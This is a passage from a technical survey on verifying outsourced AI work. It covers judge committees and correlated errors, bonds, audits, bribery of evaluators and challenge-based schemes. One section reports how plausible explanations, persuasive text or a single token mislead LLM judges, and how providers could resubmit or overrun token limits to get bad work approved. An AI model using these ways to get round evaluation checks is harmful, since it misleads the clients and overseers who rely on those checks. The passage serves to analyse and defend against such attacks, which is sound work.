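| Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B | 2 of 2 | 17 |
| The pair and Ministral 3 3B | 3 of 3 | 13 |
| The pair and Ministral 3 3B | 2 of 3 | 34 |

The third judge's votes are the same in the last two rows. Under unanimity, a new member can only block approvals. Under majority voting, two approvals are enough, so every answer that both original judges approved still passes, along with every answer that Ministral and one of them approved.

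Wrong approvals fell from 19 to 17 only because Gemma gave no usable score for two of the answers Qwen had wrongly approved, and the unanimity rule leaves a decision pending when a vote is missing. Gemma did not vote against any of Qwen's wrong approvals, so the fall does not show a benefit from a second opinion.

Missing verdicts are common. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, 38 of them because it reached its 1,024-token limit before giving a score. Other models wrote a score in the wrong format. When Sun and colleagues passed all the decisions through an escrow contract, a strict reading of the scores produced 952 payments in 1,920 cases. A more lenient reading, which extracted a score from the surrounding text without changing it, produced 67 more, 27 for good answers and 40 for bad ones.

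A larger committee is less likely to receive all its votes. If each judge answers 90% of the time, independently of the others, a three-member committee has all its votes 73% of the time and a seven-member committee 48% of the time. A unanimity rule can therefore fail completeness even if every judge would have approved.

Jain and colleagues found that majority voting was also sensitive to missing or unusable verdicts, which made up about 9.7% of their judges' verdicts. When they used a majority of the 14 judges to estimate the share of valid feedback from each model, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts reduced it to 4.8 points. A minority veto, in which any four judges can reject an output, reduced it to 2.8 points and hardly depended on the repairs. The veto still approved 69% of the invalid feedback, compared with 81% for the majority. An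 estimate of overall quality can be accurate because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out, but a client can still receive an invalid output that the judges approved.

Majority voting also requires each judge to be right more than half the time. Five of the eight smaller models that Sun and colleagues ran on their own machines approved more than half of the bad answers. If seven independent judges each approve 60% of bad outputs, a majority vote will approve 71% of them. Across all possible committees of one, three, five or seven of the eight models, the median number of bad answers approved stayed between 44 and 45 of the 72.

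### Why judges that err together count for less

Even when each judge is usually right, extra judges help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n judges vote on a bad output. Each one wrongly approves it with probability e, which is below 1/2, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the majority's error as follows:

1. One judge's error, counted as 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one, has variance e(1 − e). Two judges' errors have covariance ρe(1 − e).
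2. The fraction of wrong votes adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n², so its variance is σ² = e(1 − e)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
3. A committee of m independent judges would have variance e(1 − e)/m. The n correlated judges therefore have the same variance as n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and σ² = e(1 − e)/n_eff.
4. The majority is wrong when at least half the votes are wrong, counting ties as errors. The fraction of wrong votes then exceeds its mean, e, by at least 1/2 − e. By Cantelli's inequality, this happens with probability at most σ²/(σ² + (1/2 − e)²).

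For judges that each approve 20% of bad outputs, the formula gives:

| Judges | Correlation ρ | n_eff | σ² | Bound on majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.064 | 0.42 |
| unlimited | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.048 | 0.35 |

With correlation, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges only brings the bound down to about 0.35.

These are upper bounds, and the real error may be far lower. A majority vote of seven fully independent judges with e = 0.2 would be wrong only 3.3% of the time. The bounds are high because they use only the average error and the pairwise correlation, so they must hold for every committee with those values.

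Sun and colleagues also construct a committee to show that adding judges cannot always eliminate error. With probability ρ, all its judges copy a single verdict, which is wrong with probability e. Otherwise they vote independently. All the judges are therefore wrong together with probability at least ρe, which is 6% in the example, however many judges there are. Some correlated committees have a lower error, but a client who knows only e, ρ and the number of judges cannot rule out an error this high.

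The three very large committees below all have e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3. Their judges vote independently except when they copy a shared verdict.

| Pattern of errors on bad outputs | Majority error |
|---|---|
| On 45% of outputs each judge errs 44% of the time, and on the rest never | near 0 |
| On 30% of outputs all judges copy one verdict, which is wrong a fifth of the time | 6% |
| On 35% of outputs each judge errs slightly more than half the time, and on the rest 4% of the time | about 35% |

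In the first committee, even the difficult outputs mislead fewer than half of the judges, so a large majority is nearly always right. In the third, the difficult outputs mislead slightly more than half, so the majority is wrong on nearly all of them. The upper bound of 0.35 is therefore almost attainable, and a client cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of committee it has.

### How strongly language models' errors are correlated

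Researchers have measured these correlations on tasks with trusted answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

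The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between this panel and an independent one.

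More accurate judges do not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges made from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was wrong 6.7% of the time, which is well below the Cantelli bound of 23% but hardly better than one of them alone.

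Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture. But in Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Juries drawn from a single family can be much worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models, so high that extra votes add almost nothing. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that their errors were correlated too.

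Mixing strong and weak judges increases independence but can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six stronger ones and raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed committee's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models from different companies.

The average correlation can also miss a group of judges that share a weakness. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that judges biased towards one position on the page favoured more and more of the wrong responses. As the share of these cases rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable.

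None of these correlations can be used directly in a soundness bound, because they are computed from errors on all items, while the bound depends only on errors on bad outputs. Committee members may often disagree about good work and still make the same mistakes about bad work.

### Answers that sway the judge

A provider can usually add an explanation to its answer, and the judge reads both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation.

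| Accompanying text | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When the judges saw an explanation, their average false approval rate rose from about 58% to 70% or slightly more. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also approved more correct answers. The explanations made most judges more willing to approve answers without making them clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers.

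The effect seems to depend on text that supports the particular answer. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive arguments worked no better than ordinary justifications, so a provider can mislead the judge unintentionally. The remedies tested, such as warning the judge or having it solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

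*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that all 14 judges it tested often inflated the scores of wrong mathematical solutions that contained persuasive language. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that some judges accepted answers with no real content up to 80% of the time. In their tests, retraining a judge helped, but majority voting did not reliably help.

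Voting is a weak defence against misleading explanations because every judge reads the same text. Such an explanation can raise each judge's error rate, e, and make the judges err on the same outputs, which raises ρ. A false approval rate measured on answers without explanations therefore does not carry over to answers with them.

### Correcting a reported approval rate

If a client knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the judge's overall results. The share of outputs that the judge approves is a = g·s + (1 − g)β, which gives

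g = (a − β)/(s − β).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the paper's running example, a judge approves 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. If the judge approves 60% of a batch, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, so only half the batch is good.

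People have to label a sample of outputs to measure s and β, and the confidence interval must allow for the sizes of both that sample and the batch. In one case with these error rates, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled examples for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. They recommend labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

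The formula divides by s − β, so errors in the estimates are magnified when the judge barely distinguishes good work from bad. This difference can also change with the model that did the work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two models. The difference was 9 percentage points for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 38 points for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

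Jain and colleagues' correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's work. Using human labels for five models, they estimated the share of valid feedback with an error of at most 1.2 points. The assumption failed for Fiedler's task, though it worked for theirs, so a client should test it on each new provider's work.

A corrected rate can help a client decide whether to renew a contract for thousands of summaries. It estimates how many are bad but doesn't identify which ones, so it can't serve as a receipt for any single summary.

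### Evidence for a judged receipt

A claim that a judged receipt is sound should start from a sample of work labelled by trusted people. The sample should resemble what the provider will submit, including any explanations and attempts to sway the judge. The number of bad outputs in the sample limits how low a false approval rate it can support. By the 3/n rule, to support a rate of at most 5%, the judge must approve none of about 60 bad outputs. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, people would have to label about 800 to find that many.

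For a committee, the client can run all the judges on the same sample and count how often the committee approves bad work. This measures the error directly, without having to calculate how correlated the judges' mistakes are. The client also needs that correlation if it wants to predict the effect of adding judges or know how much a unanimous vote is worth. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose between voting rules, but if 7.5% of outputs are bad, a sample of that size would contain only seven or eight bad ones. These measurements cover honest mistakes, not approvals that a provider gets by bribing the judges.

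The receipt should also identify the scoring instructions, the cutoff, the version of each judge, the voting rule and the program that reads the scores. Even with all of these fixed, the same work may not get the same verdict twice. Sun and colleagues sent the first 12 requests to each model again, and each of the six models they reached through an online service repeated its result on 7 to 12 of them. A changed score does not always change the decision, but if it can, a provider may be able to resubmit bad work until it passes. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is approved is 89%. The agreement should limit how many times each task can be judged.

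Finally, the agreement needs to say what happens if the judge gives no verdict. If a missing verdict counts as approval, a provider might get paid by submitting something so long that the judge runs out of tokens. If it counts as rejection or leads to a refund, an honest provider may go unpaid, as in the ERC-8183 tests. A substitute judge can decide after a fixed time, but its errors add to the main judge's. Suppose the main judge approves 5% of bad outputs and gives no verdict on another 10%, and the substitute approves 30% of those. The false approval rate is then 5% + 10% × 30% = 8%.

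## Economic soundness as a minimum cost of attack

An evaluator's measured error rate accounts for honest mistakes but not bribes, and auditing one job in a thousand leaves nearly every false output undetected. Economic soundness addresses both problems by making cheating expensive. If every available attack costs more than it could earn, an attacker who cares only about money has no reason to try.

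### The definition

Let W be the event that a false output gets accepted and paid for. For an attack A with some chance of success, Sun and colleagues define the cost per success as

K(A) = E[cost(A)] / Pr[W | A].

An attack A that costs $200 and works one time in five has an expected cost per success of K(A) = $1,000. A scheme is economically sound at level c, the attack-cost floor, for a stated strategy class if K(A) ≥ c for every attack A in the class. An attacker who gains g from each success expects a profit of Pr[W | A] · (g − K(A)), which is negative whenever g is below the floor.

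Unlike a probability bound, a minimum cost of attack does not limit how often an attack succeeds. If the minimum is $1,000, an attack that costs at least that much could succeed every time. The minimum also does not determine the error rate for accepted work, which depends on how many attackers have more than $1,000 to gain.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a provider saves s by cheating on a job, an audit catches the cheat with probability p, and the provider then loses its payment R and a bond D. Cheating adds s to the provider's profit and subtracts p(R + D) on average, so honesty pays at least as well if

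p(R + D) ≥ s.

With R = $1, s = $0.50 and p = 1%, the provider must have at least $50 at stake. The payment supplies $1 of this, so the bond has to supply the other $49.

The probability p combines how often the client audits with how often the audit's test detects a cheat. If the test misses half of all cheats, p falls to 0.5%, the amount at stake must rise to $100, and the bond slightly more than doubles.

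| Jobs audited | Cheats the test detects | p | Smallest bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 10% | $4 |
| 1% | all | 1% | $49 |
| 1% | half | 0.5% | $99 |
| 0.1% | half | 0.05% | $999 |

The formula assumes that the provider keeps its saving even when caught, which is reasonable when the saving is electricity it never used. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, assumes instead that the provider gains only if the cheat goes undetected. The penalty must then exceed (1 − p)/p times the gain. If the auditor replays 10 of 200 records, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain when one record is false, but only 1.45 times when ten are. When p is small, the two formulas give nearly the same result, so the $49 bond would fall only to $48.50.

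Penalties have to be much larger when a check covers only a small part of the computation. Lim and Yong sampled three of 161 chunks on a 70-billion-parameter model, and calculate that the penalty there must exceed 53.7 times the gain from a single bad chunk. If the client audits a tenth of the requests, the multiple rises to 537. They add that the condition holds only with the safeguards against grinding, such as a single recorded commitment for each request.

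Some designs do not specify these numbers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service in which a committee reruns disputed jobs and the operator can lose its bond by a two-thirds vote. It concludes that cheating has negative expected value for any "reasonable" challenge probability. Which probabilities are reasonable depends on the bond and the gain from cheating, so a client needs all three numbers. EigenAI also has cheaper "light audits", which carry no penalty and so deter cheating only if someone follows a failed audit with a full challenge.

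### Unpaid earnings as a bond, and the cost of false accusations

Requiring a $49 deposit for every $1 job would keep most small providers out. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market instead withholds each payment for W days and confiscates all of a worker's pending payments if an audit catches it cheating. A worker that does λ jobs a day at price r then has rλW at stake without depositing anything.

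If cheating saves a share γ of the price and the audit's judge detects a fraction d of cheats, the audit rate must be at least γ/(dλW). Multiplying by λ, the worker's jobs per day, gives γ/(dW) audits per worker per day. With γ = 1, d = 0.9, a delay W of seven days and a safety factor of two, this comes to about 0.32 audits a day, whether the worker does 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

Honest workers limit how far penalties can go. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of audited honest jobs and a worker has E at stake. At audit rate p, an honest worker loses pfE per job on average. If it will tolerate losing at most a share ε of its income, then pfE ≤ εr. Deterrence requires pdE ≥ γr. Both can hold only if

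f/d ≤ ε/γ.

The condition no longer depends on the stake or the audit rate, so neither a larger bond nor more frequent audits can compensate for an inaccurate judge. If workers tolerate a 1% loss, γ = 1 and d = 0.9, the judge may flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs; if it flags 1%, no audit rate works. This is a demanding standard for tests that must allow for floating-point differences between machines, though appeals and human review can lower the effective rate of false accusations.

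### Rational proofs

The schemes so far combine an imperfect check with a penalty. Azar and Micali showed that a client can also build the incentive into the payment. They called this a rational proof. The client always accepts the provider's answer, then pays an amount that depends on the answer and on a little random checking. Under the payment rule, the provider earns the most on average by giving the true answer.

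Scoring rules for weather forecasts and other predictions supply a way to do this. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) explains that a scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. One classic example is Brier's rule. Suppose a client wants to know what fraction of a million records meet some condition. The provider reports a fraction q. The client picks one record at random, sets X = 1 if it meets the condition and X = 0 if not, and pays

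1 − (X − q)² dollars.

If the true fraction is f, the expected payment is 1 − f(1 − f) − (f − q)². The provider's report q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = f. With f = 0.6, a truthful report earns 76 cents on average and a report of 0.5 earns 75, even though the client examines only one record out of a million.

The example also shows the method's weakness. The provider loses only one cent if its report is off by ten percentage points, and a trillionth of a dollar if it is off by a single record. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, point out that a provider may not care about a fraction of a cent. They measure the strength of the incentive by the utility gap. For a yes-or-no question and a payment budget of 1, a protocol has a utility gap of γ (not Lin and Zhang's γ) if every strategy that leads to the wrong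 answer has an average payment that is lower than the best strategy's by more than 1/γ. A smaller γ means a stronger incentive.

With a budget of B, a wrong answer costs the provider at least B/γ. This must exceed what the provider saves by skipping the work. For a saving of $0.50 and γ = 100, the budget must be at least $50. The audited provider above faces the same incentive, since it has a 1% chance of losing $50. In the counting example, the budget would have to be $10 billion for an error of one record to cost the provider even one cent.

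Chen and colleagues show that a stronger incentive for honesty narrows the range of questions a client can get answered. They consider a client with very little memory and randomness who exchanges one round of messages with the provider. With a utility gap of γ, that client can get answers to exactly those questions that an efficient machine could settle with about γ simultaneous queries about NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check. A larger γ covers more questions, but the provider loses less by lying. A constant γ still covers many optimization problems. These results concern classes of problems, and nobody has used them to build a practical receipt for a language model's reply.

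### Proof of Sampling and SPEX

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, designed a protocol for networks of servers that do not trust one another:

1. The network picks a server at random, the asserter, which computes f(x) and publishes the result.
2. With probability p, the network picks n other servers, the validators, to compute f(x) independently. Otherwise it pays the asserter.
3. If all the results match, everyone receives a reward.
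4. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was honest. Dishonest servers lose a penalty S and honest ones receive their reward.

In the version for language models, n = 1 and both servers earn R. Let C be the cost of running the model and r the largest fraction of servers that might collude. Zhang and Wang show that if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)),

the protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and everyone is honest in it. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Apart from the factor 1 − r, this is the bond condition again, with C as the saving. With R = $1, S = $49 and C = $0.50, the network must check more than 1% of jobs if nobody colludes, and more than 1.25% if a fifth of the servers might.

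The claim depends on Zhang and Wang's assumption that results from servers that are not colluding match only if both are honest. This assumption can fail because the protocol uses exact arithmetic and gives both servers the same random seed. If both replace Llama-2-70B with the same 13-billion-parameter model, they will return identical wrong answers without communicating. When most servers do this, each of them saves money and rarely faces arbitration, so universal cheating can also be an equilibrium. In the language-model version, arbitration requires a two-thirds vote of all servers, which would not help if most of them were running the smaller model.

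Dallachiesa and colleagues make a narrower claim about their spot-checking protocol, SPEX, arguing that faking its proof takes a lazy provider at least as much effort as doing the work. The proof is the provider's record of its intermediate results, stored as a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can confirm whether an item is probably in it. The verifier, which the protocol assumes is honest, also tests the filter with random values, because a provider could otherwise fill it until every lookup succeeds.

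A provider must do all the work to produce a record that would pass every possible lookup, since it can't enter a correct result without knowing it. But a provider that skips one result out of ten, when the verifier checks half of them, saves a tenth of the work and passes half the time. Deterring such a provider, or one that does all the work and reports a false total, requires a penalty for failing. A client whose only penalty is to withhold the $1 payment must recheck half of all jobs to deter a provider that would save $0.50 by cheating.

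### Attackers who want their answers accepted

Besides punishing attackers, a client can exploit the fact that they usually earn nothing from a rejected answer. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) studies a client that asks several servers for a number it cannot compute, without knowing whether most of them are honest. Honest answers contain a rounding error of at most Δ. The client accepts if the highest and lowest answers differ by no more than ηΔ, and takes their midpoint as its estimate.

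Setting η = 2 accepts any two honest answers, since they differ by at most 2Δ, but it also lets the attacker cause frequent rejections with little loss to itself. A larger η gives the attacker a reason to stay within the limit but increases the error. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the client announces η and the attacker then chooses its best response.

In one example, Δ = 1, there is one honest server, and the client values an outcome at 25 times the acceptance probability minus the mean squared error. The last column follows from the other two results.

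| Threshold η | Answers accepted | Mean squared error | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 (best choice) | 80.7% | 10.07 | 10.1 |

Creating extra identities does not help the attacker, because only the highest and lowest answers matter. Nor does the client need an honest majority.

The client gets an answer with a tolerable error rather than a correct one. A mean squared error of 10 corresponds to a typical error of about 3, whereas honest servers are never off by more than 1. The result also depends on what the attacker wants. In another example, the attacker puts little value on acceptance, and at equilibrium the client accepts nothing. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe a way for the client to find a good threshold by trial when it does not know the attacker's preferences. This works against an attacker that considers only the current round. Whether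 a far-sighted attacker could mislead the client during the trials is an open question.

### What it costs to bribe an evaluator

When evaluators decide whether work is acceptable, a provider can bribe them to approve bad work. An evaluator without a bond risks only its future earnings from evaluating, so a bribe of that size is enough. The bribe needed for a newly created identity may be close to nothing, even if the escrow holds a million dollars. ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard, allows evaluators without bonds.

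Sun and colleagues calculate the minimum cost of attacking a committee of evaluators that each lock a bond b for the job. Payment requires t approvals, and an evaluator loses its bond with probability at least q for each false approval.

1. A false approval costs at least qb on average. A bribed evaluator demands this much as compensation, and an attacker that owns the evaluator bears the loss itself.
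2. If N evaluators approve falsely, the attack's expected cost is at least qb · E[N].
3. The bad work gets paid for only if N is at least t, so E[N] ≥ t · Pr[W].

The expected cost is therefore at least tqb · Pr[W], which gives a floor of tqb per success. Deterring an attacker with gain g requires

b > g/(tq).

For a committee that needs three approvals, with bonds of $1,000 each and a 50% chance of punishment, the minimum cost of attack is 3 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $1,500. To deter a gain of $6,000, each bond would have to exceed $4,000. This result holds even if the evaluators' votes are correlated.

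Step 1 depends on four assumptions. The forfeited money must leave the attacking group, so a rule that paid it to other evaluators whom the attacker also controlled would lower the minimum cost of attack. The evaluator must gain nothing else from false approval, including saved effort from not reading the work. Bribes must be enforceable, because an attacker that can promise money and not pay gets its votes for less. The penalty must apply whether or not the attack succeeds. A committee that fines only the members who disagree with the majority would fine none of the bribed evaluators in a successful attack.

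### Why a larger bond eventually stops helping

The bribery floor applies only to attackers who buy votes. A provider can also get bad work approved by misleading honest evaluators, for instance with a plausible explanation. Suppose each such submission costs $1 to prepare and a fifth of them get past the committee. The provider then spends an average of $5 per approval without bribing anyone.

Let C_err be the lowest cost per success of inducing errors, and C_dir the lowest cost per success of buying votes, which is at least tqb. An attacker limited to one method or the other will choose the cheaper, so the floor is

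min(C_dir, C_err) ≤ C_err.

In the example, the floor is $5 whether the bonds are $1,000 or $1 million. Raising it requires making honest evaluators harder to fool or each attempt more expensive, for example by charging for rejected submissions. Honest providers would also pay this charge when the committee wrongly rejects their good work.

An attacker might also bribe two evaluators and mislead the third. Sun and colleagues' bound does not cover such mixed attacks, which need a joint model of the costs of bribing and misleading evaluators.

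### Where the assumptions fail

**Gains outside the contract.** The $49 bond deters a provider that wants to save $0.50. If a third party would pay $1,000 for one false reply, the same formula requires a bond of about $100,000. *IMMACULATE* justifies auditing a small random sample on the grounds that a rational provider can benefit only by cheating on a non-negligible share of requests. That is a fair assumption about a provider cutting costs, but a provider that can sell a false reply for a large sum may benefit from cheating only once. Lin and Zhang acknowledge a similar limit. A worker may gain more than the price of the job by reselling clients' prompts, so their market sends outside workers only data that clients have agreed to expose.

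**Limited liability.** A contract can specify a penalty of $100,000, but a provider with $49 in escrow and no other assets can lose at most $49. If the provider already expects to lose that bond over another job, it has nothing more to lose by cheating on this one. The collateral must also be worth something to the provider, which is uncertain when a network pays in credits that nobody can sell. Finally, the verdict must arrive before the escrow is released.

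**New identities.** A ban or a bad reputation has little effect on a provider that can return under another name. Confiscating its money still hurts it, as long as each new identity has to put up as much as the old one. In Lin and Zhang's market, new workers have no unpaid earnings to confiscate, so the market audits their early jobs heavily. If it always audits a new worker's first job, the worker needs a bond of about a ninth of one payment. The worker goes through roughly 16 to 26 audits before its unpaid earnings reach their full level.

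**One bond for many jobs.** Suppose the provider takes 100 jobs at once with a single $49 bond. Cheating on all of them saves it $50. It has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, but it can lose the bond only once, so its expected loss is about $32, including the payments it loses on jobs where an audit catches it. Cheating now makes an average profit of $18. If one detection cost it all 100 payments as well as the bond, the expected loss would be about $94.

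A related problem arises when penalties shrink the bond over time. Many services confiscate only a fraction of the bond for each offence. With a bond of $250, a 1% audit rate and a 20% penalty, the expected penalty is $0.50 per job, just enough to deter cheating that saves $0.50. After one detection, the bond falls to $200 and the expected penalty to $0.40, so cheating is profitable from then on. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* analyses this pattern and estimates that persistent cheating would raise profits by 5.4–8.2% at EigenAI, 2.6–3.9% at VeriLLM and 1.5–2.5% at Sertn.

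Those percentages assume that the expected penalty starts out equal to the saving. The paper's parameters suggest that it starts out larger. For Sertn, a 0.5% audit rate and a penalty of 10% of a bond worth at least 1,000 payments give an expected penalty of at least half a payment, while the saving is at most a quarter of a payment. The one-job calculation is still flawed, but the profit figures probably overstate the flaw's effect for these services.

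Confiscating the whole bond at the first offence removes the problem, but then a single mistaken audit ruins an honest provider. The paper proposes more frequent audits after suspicious results, larger penalties for providers with a bad record, and a delay before providers can withdraw their bonds. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31–54%.

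The probability p depends on checkers, which are people or programs with their own costs. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that honest checking is not an equilibrium. If the provider and all other checkers are honest, a checker can save the expense of checking by reporting "success" without looking, since doing the work would produce the same report. Proof of Sampling reduces this incentive by having validators submit their own result before they see the asserter's. Collusion between providers and auditors, like idle checking, lowers p while the published audit rate stays the same.

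The calculations assume that attackers maximize expected profit. The minimum cost of attack may not deter a competitor that wants to discredit a service, or a government that wants to corrupt an analysis, because either may consider $1,500 a low price.

An evaluator that took a bribe to approve a summary or a design can claim an honest difference of opinion, whereas anyone can show that an approval of a wrong hash or a badly sorted list was false. Sun and colleagues note that subjective tasks may offer no evidence that q is above zero. If q is zero, so is tqb, however large the bond. One could measure q by planting false approvals and counting how many lead to a penalty. If all of 60 planted cases did, that would support a q of at least 95% for cases of that kind, but bribed evaluators would probably choose borderline work, where punishment is less likely.

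### The evidence an economic claim needs

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The attacker's gain is below the floor | an estimate of the most that anyone could make from one false output, and a cap on what one receipt can release |
| Audits catch cheats with probability p | detection rates for the cheats in the strategy class, and records of audits carried out |
| Honest providers can afford the penalties | the judge's false accusation rate on each type of hardware, after appeals |
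| The penalty is collectible | locked funds with a known resale value, and a forfeiture rule that runs before withdrawal |
| A new identity does not escape the penalty | the bond and audit schedule that newcomers face |
| The bond covers everything at risk | a public list of the open jobs that depend on each bond |
| Checkers are independent and do the work | ownership records, random selection, and planted errors that a real check would find |
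| Evaluators are costly to mislead | attempts by hired attackers to win approval for bad work, with the cost of each success |
| Attackers want money | an assessment of who would benefit from a false output, since a provider's past behaviour cannot reveal a new attacker's motives |
| Misconduct leads to a penalty with probability q | a written definition of misconduct, and the share of known cases that ended in forfeiture |

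## Acceptance unless someone challenges

A penalty deters cheating only if someone shows that the provider cheated. The audits described so far send checkers to a random sample of jobs, whereas optimistic schemes let anyone challenge an output. The provider posts its output with a bond, and a payment contract accepts the output unless a challenger disproves it within a set time. The receipt consists of the posted claim and the expired deadline.

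### What an expired deadline establishes

When the time runs out, the client knows only that nobody objected successfully. To infer that the output is right, it must assume that a false output would have met a challenger who

- has the committed weights, the input and enough hardware to rerun the job
- reruns it before the deadline and notices the error
- can afford the deposit and the cost of a dispute
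- can get the challenge recorded in time
- has not taken money to keep quiet.

In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) describe a system that runs models for blockchain programs. They assume that for every claim either the provider or at least one verifier is honest, that the data are available, and that nobody can block a challenge. If each of ten verifiers is malicious with probability 1/2, at least one is honest with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 99.9%. This figure is valid only if the verifiers are independent, and it is useful only if the honest ones check the claims rather than leaving the checking to one another.

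Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) reject this assumption as unrealistic in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, which presents the Truebit system. They doubt that anyone in a large public system would keep donating computing time without a reason.

Keeping prompts private reduces the number of possible challengers, because a client who wants strangers to check a reply from the 405-billion-parameter model must show them the prompt. If the client shows it only to a few approved auditors, the provider may know whom to bribe.

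A longer window gives challengers more time but delays payment to honest providers. Hostile challengers can add to the delay. If nine of them dispute a correct result one after another, and each dispute takes two hours, the provider waits an extra 18 hours. Challengers therefore usually have to post a deposit too, which they lose if the result was right.

### Finding the first disputed step

A payment contract cannot rerun a language model to settle a dispute. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that a weak client can still find the right answer by giving the task to several servers, as long as at least one is honest. In this method, called refereed delegation, a referee makes the servers narrow their disagreement to one step and recomputes only that step. The referee may be the client or a contract.

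Suppose the task is to add up the list 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 2, 6, 1. Two parties report different totals, and each has committed to its running totals.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Second party | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 24 | 25 |

1. The referee asks for the totals after step 4. Both are 10, so the parties first differ somewhere in steps 5 to 8.
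2. After step 6 the totals are 17 and 18, which leaves steps 5 and 6.
3. After step 5 they are 15 and 16, so the parties first differ at step 5.
4. The referee computes 10 + 5 = 15 and rejects the second party's claim.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 8 steps take 3 rounds and 2²⁰ steps (about a million) take 20. A party that lies about a midpoint only moves the disagreement to a different step. The parties always agree at the start of the stretch and disagree at its end, so they finish with a single step whose input they agree on and whose output they dispute. If one party is honest, the referee will get that party's output when it runs the step.

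In real protocols the state after each step is large, so the parties compare hashes of it. They can also save rounds by posting more checkpoints at once. If they divide the disputed steps into 32 parts each round, four rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to a single one. A party that misses a reply deadline loses the dispute.

Anchuri and colleagues apply the method to single neurons. A running total contains everything the next step needs, but a neuron's value depends on many earlier activations, so two traces could agree at one neuron after differing at earlier ones. Each party therefore commits to every activation together with a hash of all the activations before it. If the parties' entries match at one position, all their earlier activations match too. At the end, both parties open the activations and committed weights that feed the disputed neuron, and the referee recomputes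 its value.

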